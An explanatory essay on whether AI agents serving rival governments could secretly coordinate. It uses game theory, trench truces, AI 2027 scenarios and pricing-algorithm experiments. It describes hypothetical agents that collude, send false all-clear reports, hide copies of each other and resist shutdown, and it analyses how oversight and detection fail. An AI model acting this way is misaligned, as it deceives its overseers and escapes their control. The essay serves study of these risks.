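# Secret Coordination Between AI Systems Serving Rival Governments

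## What would count as secret coordination between rival governments' AI systems?

Secret coordination here means that AI systems working for different governments cooperate without either government's authorisation or knowledge. The idea draws on work in economics on how pricing software can settle on high prices without any agreement between firms, and on AI safety research into groups of AI systems that work together against the people who run them. Nobody has publicly documented a case between different governments' AI systems.

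A case might begin with the United States and China each putting an autonomous cyber agent on the network of a port in a third country, with orders to find and remove hostile software. Within a day the agents find each other, but neither removes anything. For three months they work around each other without exchanging any messages, and both send home daily reports that list no hostile software.

When two rival governments' AI agents both refrain from attacking, they are secretly coordinating if each holds back because the other does and would strike if the other struck. They are not coordinating if each would have held back whatever the other did, possibly because both perform poorly. Attacks can fail to occur for many reasons, so the absence of one does not by itself show coordination.

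### The vocabulary

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, with little human direction. Its principal is the person or body it acts for, which here is a government. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as working in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts with the tools it has, observes the result and repeats. They add that words such as "negotiating" and "colluding", when applied to agents, describe patterns of behaviour without implying understanding or intent. The same applies to "truce", "partner" and "betrayal" below.

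Coordination is explicit when the agents exchange messages. For example, one cyber agent might leave a note in a file that it expects the other to read. Tacit coordination arises without messages, from each side watching what the other does, as at the port.

Researchers disagree about how much of this to call collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) uses the usual definition from the study of markets, in which several actors depart from the rules together to gain an advantage at others' expense, with or without communication. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) adds secrecy, and judges departures against the rules the system's designer intended. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) requires explicit or implicit communication and an outside party's judgment that the agents' actions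 are harmful, but the agents need not be rational or even have coherent goals. Under that definition, the port agents would collude only if leaving the other's software in place counts as an implicit message, which is arguable.

The outside judge is a useful idea, but it is harder to apply when the principals are rivals. When firms fix prices, everyone knows that the customers lose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and most organisations would want to avoid all three. But governments that send agents against each other have ordered the conflict, so cooperation between those agents departs from orders almost by definition, though it may still be the better outcome. Below, "collusion" therefore means only cooperation between agents at the expense of a principal or third parties, while "secret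 coordination" also includes harmless cases.

### Who loses by it

Mutually acceptable restraint is secret coordination that both governments would accept if they knew about it. Suppose the port's network also runs the safety controls on its fuel tanks, and each agent stays out of those controls as long as the other does. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to be blamed for a fire, and officials in both capitals would probably have ordered this restraint if they had thought of it.

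Restraint comes at a government's expense when it sacrifices the legitimate aims of at least one government. For example, Washington might deploy an agent at an American electricity company to protect the grid. The agent finds Chinese software that could cut the power, but leaves it there because the Chinese agent is sparing American software on a network in China. The grid remains open to attack, and the American agent tells its operators every morning that all is well.

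Joint action against both governments serves the systems' own ends and harms both principals. Two agents might each hide a copy of the other so that neither government could shut either of them down. *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario, describes American and Chinese systems striking a bargain that harms both countries. Such action requires systems that are badly misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals far from those their developers or principals intended. Restraint could result from much milder misalignment, such as training that left an agent a little too reluctant to do damage.

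Acceptable restraint is hard to distinguish from restraint that harms a government. The distinction depends on what the government would say if it knew, and parts of a government may disagree. A foreign ministry may welcome a quiet truce that an intelligence service would call sabotage. The answer can also change over time. The truce at the port may harm nobody in a calm year, but the same behaviour by the same agents would harm one of the governments in the week before a war if its navy was counting on access to the port.

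### What resembles it

Using an authorised channel as intended is easy to distinguish from secret coordination. If two governments linked their patrol drones to exchange collision warnings, the drones would be cooperating as ordered. Secret coordination could begin over that link only if the drones used it for something else.

Deterrence is harder to distinguish from secret coordination. A commander may order an agent not to attack wherever the other side could hit back harder, and an agent under such orders will leave a capable rival alone. An agent in a tacit truce will do the same, for much the same reason. The deterred agent differs in that its government told it to weigh the risk of retaliation, and it reports the rival it found.

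A model that openly refuses an order is not coordinating in secret, even if the rival government's model refuses the same order on the same day. Both governments know about the refusals immediately, and neither refusal depends on the other.

Two systems can also make the same error independently, and common ancestry makes this more likely. Chinese developers publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House Select Committee on China, warned that users can adapt and rename such a model and build it into products that carry the original's training and behaviour without disclosing its origin. The committees' chairmen also cite federal findings that Chinese developers harvested the outputs of American models to replicate their abilities, so Chinese models could also resemble American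 ones. If both port agents had inherited the same blind spot, each would overlook the other and file an honest but mistaken report. In principle, making one agent attack would distinguish a shared blind spot from a truce, because the other agent would retaliate only if there had been a truce.

Hacking can also look like coordination. In an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva expect states and others to trick AI agents into giving up valuable information, for instance through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an agent reads. An American agent that Chinese operators had manipulated this way might well stop attacking Chinese systems. But one of the two governments would know about it, so this would be espionage rather than secret coordination between AI systems.

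### Where the systems could meet

Reid and colleagues group deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may run all the agents, several organisations may deploy them under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on public infrastructure with nobody in charge. Rival governments' agents mostly fall into the last group, where each government controls at most its own side of the interaction.

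The public evidence is strongest for cyber operations. In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command set up a unit called Task Force Lexington to build agents for specific cyber jobs. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by October the unit had mapped out an entire defensive team of agents, trained agents in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and let them work inside the Army's own network. Humans check the agents' work and retrain them between tasks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that no agent had strayed so far and that the command means to reduce the guardrails gradually. For now, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* (2026), commanders decide which operational risks the agents may handle.

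The Army's offensive programme is younger and still in development. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) described documents on ECHOTRIBBLE, a project to build agents that find their way through an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets there. According to the documents, neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily, disabling it completely or deleting it. If the agent makes that choice, it has considerable room to hold back without anyone noticing.

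The evidence on the Chinese side is mostly purchasing records from the House investigation, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises. A notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range (a training network). A request in May named four Chinese model families for developing software and AI agents on a military network with no internet access. Agents that stay on such a network cannot interact with foreign ones. The records show what the military wanted to buy, and the committees identified no live operation that used DeepSeek.

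Live use may nevertheless have begun. US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using Artex, an AI-powered tool that automates attacks, to breach several American agencies and reach sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Beijing denies allegations of this kind. Even if the officials are right, the account mentions no AI defender, so it describes at most one side of an encounter between rival AI systems.

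Drones and patrols would bring rival systems physically close to each other, for example over the Taiwan Strait. Chinese state television gave the first full demonstration of the Atlas drone swarm system in March 2026. Liang's *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (2026) relays an article from the state electronics group CETC claiming that China is moving from small demonstrations to systematic deployment. CETC has an interest in making that claim, and a televised demonstration falls short of an actual patrol. Still, there is pressure to delegate decisions. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, consider drone war too fast for their own chain of command. American analysts doubt that the party will let officers decide for themselves.

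In a crisis, AI systems advising rival governments would interact only through the leaders they advise. InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the United States has used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran. It also describes a Chinese major general, Zhu Xiaoqian, who wants algorithms to draft the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. IANS reported that China's military sought servers in January 2026 for a command system that would support work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Two advisory systems could coordinate by slanting their advice in the same direction, each making a strike look less attractive than it was. An ordinary fault would produce very similar advice. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (2026) reports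 the *PLA Daily*'s concern about models that alter facts to match their users' biases. Two such models advising cautious leaders would both counsel restraint without coordinating.

Negotiation support and financial markets are more speculative cases. If two rival ministries each used a model to draft offers and analyse replies, each model would read text the other had written, which is a kind of contact even when diplomats conduct the talks. For markets, SIPRI's researchers cite the flash crash of 2010, when escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute collapse that cost around a trillion dollars. The crash shows that interacting automated systems can do great damage within minutes, but it was an accident in a commercial market and involved no agreement between the algorithms.

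### Who stands in between

For now, the decisions rest mostly with people. Washington and Beijing have both publicly endorsed human control, and the *PLA Daily* often repeats the theme. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles for those that explicitly reserve the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. There were 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI as a whole grew more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513. Lim cautions that these counts show the position the institution keeps authorising, not whether it is sincere or what its officers privately think. He also notes that Xi Jinping has removed most of the experienced commanders on whom the promise of human control depends, and reads the turn to AI as partly a substitute for officers Xi does not trust.

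Relying on the human in between has another problem. Approval rules exist to stop an agent from doing something its government would not want. They work much less well against omissions, because an officer cannot review an attack that the agent never proposes. At the port, requiring human approval for every deletion would have made no difference.

### What it would take

Idowu and colleagues list the conditions economists have identified for cartels to hold together: a small set of actors who deal with each other repeatedly and can observe each other, high stakes with clear mutual gains, barriers to newcomers, a way to catch and punish cheats, and weak outside oversight. Rival states' cyber agents would easily meet some of these conditions, since there are few players and no regulator oversees them.

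1. **A reason to cooperate.** Each agent must do better with the truce than without it, by the measure of whatever its training led it to pursue. Firms in a cartel take home the profits. What an agent would get out of sparing a rival is far less obvious.
2. **A partner.** There has to be another agent that can return the favour and is disposed to, and the first agent has to recognise it as one.
3. **A way to signal.** This can be a message or, in tacit coordination, conduct that the other side can see and interpret, such as leaving its software in place day after day.
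4. **A way to punish betrayal.** If one agent strikes, the other must notice and be able to strike back, or the truce rewards whoever breaks it. Confession is also betrayal, and it can pay handsomely: the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel to which it belonged.
5. **Concealment.** Both governments must fail to notice, for as long as the truce lasts. The port agents would have to keep filing false reports to operators who may have other sources on that network, and one honest report from either agent could give the whole thing away.

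## Why would agents on opposite sides cooperate against their own side's wishes?

An agent could spare a rival simply because it expects the rival to return the favour. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, models this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

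At the port, cooperating means leaving the other agent's software alone, and betraying means removing it. Axelrod used the payoffs below to illustrate the game in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Each number is what the agent on the left receives.

| | The other agent holds back | The other agent strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent holds back** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Agent strikes** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

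The points stand for whatever the agent's training led it to pursue, and its government may value the same outcomes differently. If the agents meet only once, both strike, and each gets 1 point when it could have had 3.

### When a truce pays

Repetition changes the sums, because each agent can punish tomorrow what the other does today. Suppose each holds back until the other strikes, and from then on strikes in every round. Let δ (delta) be the weight on the next round compared with the present one. A δ of 0.9 could mean, for example, that there is a 10% chance of the encounter ending before the next round. An agent that keeps the truce collects R in every round:

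R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

An agent that strikes collects T once and P in every round after that:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Keeping the truce is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With Axelrod's payoffs, the truce can last if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. If it counts 90% as much (δ = 0.9), keeping the truce is worth 30 points and breaking it is worth 14.

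A more forgiving strategy can sustain cooperation only if the players expect to interact for longer. Axelrod's best-known strategy, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of his computer tournaments, and it won again when he reran the first with a 1% chance of misreading the other player's move. But a player can exploit tit for tat by alternating between betrayal and cooperation, and with these payoffs the player gains by doing this unless δ is at least two thirds. In simulations, pricing software has learned punishments of this general kind without being programmed to use them.

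A truce fails if both agents know when their interaction will end. In the last round, neither can lose future cooperation by attacking, so both attack. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Governments might therefore make truces harder to sustain by replacing their agents on a fixed schedule, unless the replacements continue the truce.

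A high δ does not produce a truce by itself either. Axelrod proved that permanent hostility is always stable too, because nobody gains by being the only one to hold back. Cooperation can start if cooperators meet each other often enough. With his payoffs and δ = 0.9, players of tit for tat do better than a hostile population once about one in 21 of their encounters is with each other. This could matter for AI systems because one model may run on thousands of networks at once, though an agent would still have to recognise a willing partner.

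### Adding a government that watches

Nobody supervises the players in this game. Suppose instead that in each round of the truce, a government discovers it with probability q and forces its agent to fight, after which both agents get P in every later round. The truce survives to the next round with probability 1 − q, so the weight on future cooperation falls from δ to δ(1 − q).

To see what this does to the condition, count only the points above P, which the agents would get anyway. The truce is then worth (R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − q)), and a betrayal is worth T − P. Setting the first at or above the second gives:

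δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the truce remains worthwhile as long as 1 − q is at least 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The agents would do better to strike only if the chance of detection, q, exceeded about 44% a round.

A government needs that detection rate to deter a truce, but a much lower rate is enough to end one. If a government catches 20% of truces a round, agents still gain by trying, yet the average truce lasts only five rounds and about one in nine survives ten. The detection rate per round, q, depends heavily on how long a round is. Agents that can act every second might get through thousands of rounds between two human inspections, which makes q tiny.

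The 44% threshold also assumes that the agents lose only the truce if they are discovered. If the government instead retrains or restricts a guilty agent so that it permanently gets 0 points a round, the threshold drops to about 13%, provided the agent's training gave it something to lose by being retrained. A bigger payoff for betrayal helps the government too. If T rises from 5 to 9 because a surprise strike could disable the rival completely, the threshold drops from 44% to about 17%.

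Nobody has measured these payoffs for a military cyber agent, so the percentages are illustrations. The formula establishes that a truce requires an agent whose own payoffs are higher under peace with the rival than in a fight, but doesn't require shared loyalty or a common language. That is a substantial assumption about the agent's payoffs when its government wants the fight.

### Live and let live

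Soldiers on the Western Front of the First World War met that assumption. In many places British, French and German units left each other alone, against their generals' orders. The sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed this "live and let live" system from diaries, letters and memoirs covering nearly all of the 57 British divisions. He estimated that truces occurred in about a third of the British divisions' tours in the trenches. *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation* reprints Axelrod's chapter on the trenches, which takes its history from Ashworth.

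According to Pan Macmillan's synopsis of Ashworth's *Trench Warfare 1914-18*, small-scale fighting took up 90% of soldiers' time in combat and left them choices that a major battle did not. Axelrod treats each battalion, about a thousand men, as a player. Opposing battalions faced each other across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. Each would have liked to weaken the other in case of a big attack, but both preferred a quiet sector to a steady exchange of casualties.

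The generals had different incentives. The Allied command had adopted a strategy of attrition and counted equal losses as a gain, because Germany would run out of men first. At that level, one side's loss was nearly the other's gain, so the two commands had little reason to cooperate.

The truces often began without talks. In November 1914 both armies brought food up to the line after dark, and the front went quiet at that hour. Within a few nights British ration parties were laughing and chatting on their way back. In other places heavy rain stopped the fighting, and it did not resume when the weather cleared. Soldiers also saw that shelling the enemy's supply road would lead the enemy to shell theirs. Once one kind of restraint had lasted a while, the men extended it to longer hours and other weapons, and neighbouring units copied it.

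Some truces were explicit. According to Yvonne Chiu's essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, 100,000 British and German soldiers stopped fighting at Christmas 1914. Elsewhere men arranged quiet hours by shouting or marked safe places with a flag. Commanders could see and hear these truces, and they stopped most of them by court-martialling several soldiers and punishing whole battalions, but tacit truces were much harder to prosecute.

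The soldiers maintained the truce by threatening each other. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, showing the British what they could do to a man. When one side went too far, the other often fired back two or three shots for each one. French troops told the British unit relieving them that they never fired first but returned two shots for every one they received. Battalions changed places about every eight days, and the departing men explained the local understanding to their replacements, so the truce continued after the soldiers who had made it left.

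The artillery was a weak point in the informal truces between opposing infantry, because gunners were further back and had less to fear from retaliation. Infantrymen were therefore very friendly to the artillery's forward observers and asked them not to start trouble.

Senior officers noticed the truces. One British staff officer saw Germans strolling about within rifle range and concluded that the men opposite them "evidently did not know there was a war on". Knowing about the truces did not help much, because an officer could not easily tell whether a soldier had missed on purpose. When headquarters asked one unit for proof that it had patrolled no man's land, the unit sent a piece from a coil of German wire that it kept for the purpose. Gunners shelled the same spot at the same time every day so that the other side could stay away. As Chiu points out, this still looked like a battle from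 outside, and units could report how long it had lasted and how much ammunition they had used.

In Axelrod's account, raids ended the system. Headquarters ordered parties of ten to two hundred men to enter the enemy's trenches and kill or capture whoever was there. The soldiers could not fake a raid, because a successful one produced prisoners, a failed one produced casualties, and the two sides could hardly exchange live soldiers or dead bodies. Raids also wrecked the soldiers' practice of measured retaliation, because neither side knew after a raid whether another was coming, and headquarters could order the reply and decide its size.

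The British command ordered the raids to show its French allies that it was doing its share and because it thought raiding was good for morale, not to break truces. Headquarters nonetheless destroyed the system of truces without having to find each one, because it demanded results instead of effort. Like the shelling returns, the port agents' daily reports describe activity, and the government has to infer what that activity achieved.

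How well the game fits the trenches is disputed. A writer at Good Authority, a political science site, argues that Axelrod misapplied the theory, and notes that the political scientist Joanne Gowa made the same point in a 1986 review. Axelrod's reading depends on the claim that shooting benefited a soldier in the short run whatever the enemy did. If firing mostly exposed him to danger and gained him nothing, holding back was the safest choice even if he never expected to face the same enemy again. The puzzle would then be how armies got anyone to fight. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, objects that sniping, shelling and retaliation continued throughout the truces without escalating, a pattern that two strict tit-for-tat players would not produce. Axelrod suggested that retaliation died down because many shots missed.

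Evidence of threats, handovers and measured retaliation suggests that at least some of the trench truces were conditional on the other side's behaviour. If soldiers on both sides would have held back anyway, the quiet sectors were not coordination.

The soldiers also wanted to stay alive, and their generals were willing to sacrifice them. An AI agent that its developer copies and deletes every day may not care about surviving. Cooperating changed the soldiers' preferences too. After a salvo interrupted one truce, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. Axelrod takes this as a sign that long cooperation had made the men care about each other, not just fear reprisals.

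### Officials and side deals

Agents can also cooperate against their principals' wishes outside of war. In 1974 the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described "transgovernmental relations", direct dealings between parts of different governments that their cabinets or chief executives do not closely control. Officials in two countries may share a profession, a problem and a dislike of the same domestic opponents, and they may form coalitions across the border to get their way at home. Most of this is harmless or useful, but it shows that a shared task can give agents interests that conflict with their own side's, without any dramatic disloyalty.

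The economist Jean Tirole developed a theory of such secret bargains in 1986. In his model, a principal hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would cost the worker money, and the worker can pay the supervisor to hide it, a deal Tirole called a side contract. The principal can prevent these deals by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it. This makes honesty expensive and sometimes leads the principal to accept less efficient arrangements.

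The port agents fit this model fairly well if each one is a supervisor that could expose the other and can offer its silence in exchange for payment. However, Tirole assumed that the parties would honour their side contract. Rivals have no court to enforce theirs, so they need some other means, such as the threat of retaliation in the repeated game. It is also unclear what would count as payment to an AI agent. A government can offer an official a bonus, but it would need to know what goals its agent was pursuing before it could outbid a rival.

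### The case that advanced systems would have common cause

The systems might also cooperate because both are subject to human control. If two governments each build a powerful AI system whose goals differ from that government's, both systems risk being corrected or shut down. They could gain by helping each other avoid this, even if they wanted quite different things afterwards. This would be joint action against both governments, which goes far beyond a local truce.

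*AI 2027* depicts this kind of cooperation in its "race" ending. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps using its misaligned Agent-4 because China is only two months behind. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By 2028, only DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese system, understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it recognises behaviour it would adopt itself given the chance. The two systems have different goals, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

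The first result of their bargain is an arms race. Agent-5 warns the American military about terrifying Chinese weapons, the Chinese systems warn Beijing about American ones, and both governments hand over more factories and more of their armed forces. In 2029 the two systems propose peace. Both countries agree to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which supposedly serves everyone but actually carries out a compromise between the two misaligned systems. Governments looking only for suspicious restraint would have missed this conspiracy because it looked like rivalry for a year.

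An appendix to *AI 2027* explains how such a deal could hold without trust. Each side replaces its machines in stages, under inspection. If one side cheats when the exchange is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new system and all of its opponent's. The method requires giving a superintelligent system exactly the goals in the treaty, which *AI 2027* says is impossible today.

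The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) varies the story by adding more American companies and letting Agent-4 resist its shutdown. Expecting to be caught, Agent-4 allows Chinese hackers to steal it. Deep-1, the Chinese system that receives it, is also misaligned and chooses to cooperate. The two form something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both spread through the Chinese company's work. Each would prefer to cooperate while that helped and betray the other once it could seize power alone, but neither ever can, so they stay together. In repeated-game terms, their dependence on each other keeps the temptation to betray low and future cooperation valuable.

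Both stories include a bargain, which is weak evidence that one would happen in reality, though the stories are by people who think hard about the subject. The second story borrows Consensus-1 from the first, and its lead author tried other endings before returning to that one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, comments that the sudden upheaval and grand treaty feel a little too fast and too optimistic to him, although similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

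Several arguments for common cause do not depend on either plot. One is that AI systems might be able to negotiate faster and in more detail with each other than with their governments. Rivals who hate each other often combine against a weaker party. European powers fought one another for centuries and still divided much of Africa between them. A local ruler who tried to set two of them against each other met their envoys now and then, while the powers dealt with each other constantly and could make counter-offers he never heard about. Humans might be in a similar position if they tried to control several powerful systems by playing them off against each other, for instance by having one supervise another. This popular idea relies on systems misaligned with humans also being misaligned with each other, but they could cooperate even if they were.

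Agents might also cooperate because they reason alike. If two exact copies of a system play the prisoner's dilemma once, in identical circumstances, and each knows the other is a copy, they will make the same choice. They will therefore get either 3 points each for cooperating or 1 point each for defecting. On one view of rational choice, this means they should cooperate, even without future rounds or messages, though philosophers dispute that view. The argument also weakens quickly as the resemblance becomes less exact, and American and Chinese systems are not copies, even if some of them share ancestry.

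Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, made the broader claim in 2019 that AI systems will probably be able to coordinate far more easily than people can. Two systems might, for example, merge into one that pursues a weighted combination of their goals. Human rivals cannot merge, so they need contracts, courts and hostages to enforce their agreements. AI systems would need much less enforcement if they could inspect each other's workings and verify the merged successor. That would depend on reliable verification, and today's developers cannot reliably verify the goals of their own models.

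### Why the bargain might fail

The most direct objection is that misaligned systems have no natural loyalty to each other. A system pursuing an odd goal has no more reason to favour another system's odd goal than to favour a human goal. This is correct, and it refutes the idea that AI systems would stick together like a nation. It does less to weaken the argument that they would cooperate because each stands to gain. Traders and cartel members cooperate without sharing goals, as do DeepCent-2 and Agent-5 in *AI 2027*.

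Still, if the systems cooperate because of what they expect to gain, humans can make competing offers. A government could promise to preserve a system, or to give weight to what it wants, in return for exposing a conspiracy, which would raise T in the game. The offer would have to be large enough, and the system would need reason to believe it. A conspirator's promise of half of everything might be more attractive than a government's promise of a pardon, but the conspirator could deliver only if the conspiracy succeeded.

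A second obstacle is that the other system may be honest. Suppose, for illustration, that each government's system has a 30% chance of being willing to conspire. If the chances are independent, both are willing only 9% of the time. The chances may well be correlated, because developers use similar training methods and sometimes train on each other's outputs. But a system that approaches an unwilling one reveals itself, so even a thoroughly misaligned system could do better by keeping quiet. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 takes the risk when it already expects to be shut down.

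In the same scenario, Elara-3, an honest American model whose training has largely succeeded, receives a secret offer from Agent-4 and Deep-2, the improved version of Deep-1. The two systems offer to leave Earth alone if Elara-3 agrees to divide the rest of the universe with them. Elara-3 negotiates terms and then reports the entire discussion to the White House, which accepts the deal because it sees no alternative. The other two systems tell their own governments only about the accompanying arms treaty.

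The AI Futures Project concludes that aligned and misaligned systems each have advantages. An aligned system can tell the truth, which helps when investigators compare stories, and it can count on human support if people work out which system to believe. Misaligned systems can break laws and threaten harm without human permission. In the scenario, Elara-3's honesty keeps its own government informed, but humanity still gives up three quarters of space because the other two systems can do so much damage. The lead author says he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, which is partly why the scenario includes an honest system.

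Even AI systems that are willing to conspire have to agree on terms. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard theory of war to conflict between humans and AI systems. In this theory, fighting is destructive, so there is nearly always a division of the spoils that both sides should prefer to a fight. Wars happen when the two sides cannot find that division or cannot trust each other to keep to it.

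Suppose two systems are competing for resources worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. If both think the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 50 points from a fight and the weaker one expects 30. Both would then accept any split that gives the stronger one between 50 and 70 points. But if the stronger one thinks its chance is 80% and the weaker one thinks its own chance is 60%, the stronger one will demand at least 70 points and the weaker one at least 50. Those demands total 120 points, more than the 100 available, so they fight.

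Goldstein expects such disagreements between humans and AI systems because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two may analyse information very differently. He adds that when AI is improving rapidly, a side that will be much stronger next year cannot credibly promise to keep accepting this year's terms. He also thinks humans and AI systems would lack focal points, which are obvious dividing lines, such as borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, that enemies can agree on without much discussion.

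These arguments have mixed implications for a bargain between two AI systems. Rival governments hide their systems' abilities, so misjudgments are likely, and a sudden jump in one system's power could destroy a bargain. But two AI systems may understand each other better than either understands people, and may find focal points in things that mean little to humans. Goldstein's reasons for expecting humans and AI systems to fail at bargaining could therefore be reasons to expect the AI systems to reach a deal with each other first.

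Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* raises similar doubts about the bargain between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. If Agent-5 is much more capable, DeepCent-2 cannot check that the successor they build together includes DeepCent-2's goals. It might demand so much in return for taking that risk that Agent-5 would refuse. Combining the two systems' values could also take a long time, because those values are spread throughout each network. The longer it takes, the more likely it is that human overseers will grow suspicious or that someone will build a stronger system. Gatlen guesses there is about a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately. Gatlen says this figure is an intuition, but the argument that the weaker party cannot verify the deal is strong.

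Gatlen also considers a cruder deal. Suppose open conflict would have a 50% chance of destroying both systems, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control. Both would do better with a lottery that deletes one of them at random, with an 80% chance that Agent-5 survives and a 20% chance that DeepCent-2 does, because each would double its chance of surviving. But they would need a way to make the loser accept deletion, since no third party would be strong enough to enforce the result. The staged replacement in *AI 2027* is meant to solve that problem, but it requires the ability to verify goals, which Gatlen doubts the systems would have in time.

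All of this applies only to systems that have already turned against their governments. A loyal system, however capable, has no motive to conspire against its government and would report an invitation from the rival's system. A very capable American system that served American aims would therefore be a worse partner for a conspiracy than a mediocre one that did not.

Governments are sometimes in a prisoner's dilemma themselves, as when each would rather leave the other's power grid alone than lose its own. A loyal agent could then hold back for its government's sake without being ordered to, and expect the rival to do the same. But it would have no reason to hide this from its government. At the port, a loyal agent might well decide to spare the Chinese software, and it would say so in that evening's report.

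## What do pricing algorithms show about cooperation without communication?

Pricing software provides the best evidence so far that machines can learn to hold back because a rival does. A shop that undercuts its competitor gains customers, but if both keep cutting prices, both earn less. The agents at the port face much the same dilemma. Economists have studied this by letting pricing algorithms compete in simulated markets where they cannot exchange messages.

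### How two algorithms learn to keep prices high

Most later work builds on an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated firms sold similar products over repeated rounds, and a separate algorithm set each firm's price. The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error, and had no prior information about the market and no instructions to cooperate.

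A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table of scores. Here it could choose among 15 prices and remembered only what both firms had charged in the last round. That made 225 possible situations (15 × 15), each with 15 scores, one for each price the algorithm could charge next. A score estimates the firm's profit from charging that price in that situation, counting later rounds as well as the present one. After each round, the algorithm updates the score of the price it has just charged:

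new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

The learning rate, α (alpha), sets how far one round can move the score, and δ is again the weight on the next round. At first the algorithm picks prices at random so that it tries them all. Over time it experiments less and charges the price with the highest score more often.

The last term in the formula lets the algorithm learn that undercutting has consequences. On a convenient scale, each firm in this market earns about 22 a round if both charge the competitive price, where neither could gain by changing its price alone. Each earns about 34 if both charge the monopoly price, the price a single owner of both firms would choose. A firm can earn about 41 in one round by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price.

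Suppose both firms are charging the monopoly price, with α at 0.15 and δ at 0.9, and one firm's algorithm scores keeping that price and undercutting it equally, at 340. The algorithm tries undercutting and earns 41, but the rival usually answers with a low price, so the best score in the next situation is 300. The new score for undercutting is 0.85 × 340 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.9 × 300), or about 336. Keeping the price high earns 34 and leads back to the same situation, so its score stays at 340, and the algorithm will now choose to keep the price high.

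The rival is learning in the same way at the same time, so nothing guarantees that the two tables will settle. In nearly every run they did, typically after hundreds of thousands of rounds. Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with an index of profit:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0% means the firms earn what they would under competition, and 100% means they earn as much as a monopolist. The algorithms reached between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the main experiment the average was 85%, or a profit of about 32 on the scale above. The average fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

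Calvano and colleagues tested whether each algorithm was holding back because of the other, which high prices alone would not prove. Once prices had settled, they forced one algorithm to undercut its rival for a single round. In the next round, the rival cut its price too. The first algorithm was free to choose again, but it also charged a low price, even though its rival's last price had been high. This suggests that it had learned to anticipate a price war. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the time, the algorithm that had undercut its rival lost more in the price war than it had gained by undercutting.

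In the formula for a lasting truce, the players punish a betrayal forever, but these algorithms nearly always returned to cooperating. They needed to, because otherwise one random experiment during training could have started a permanent price war.

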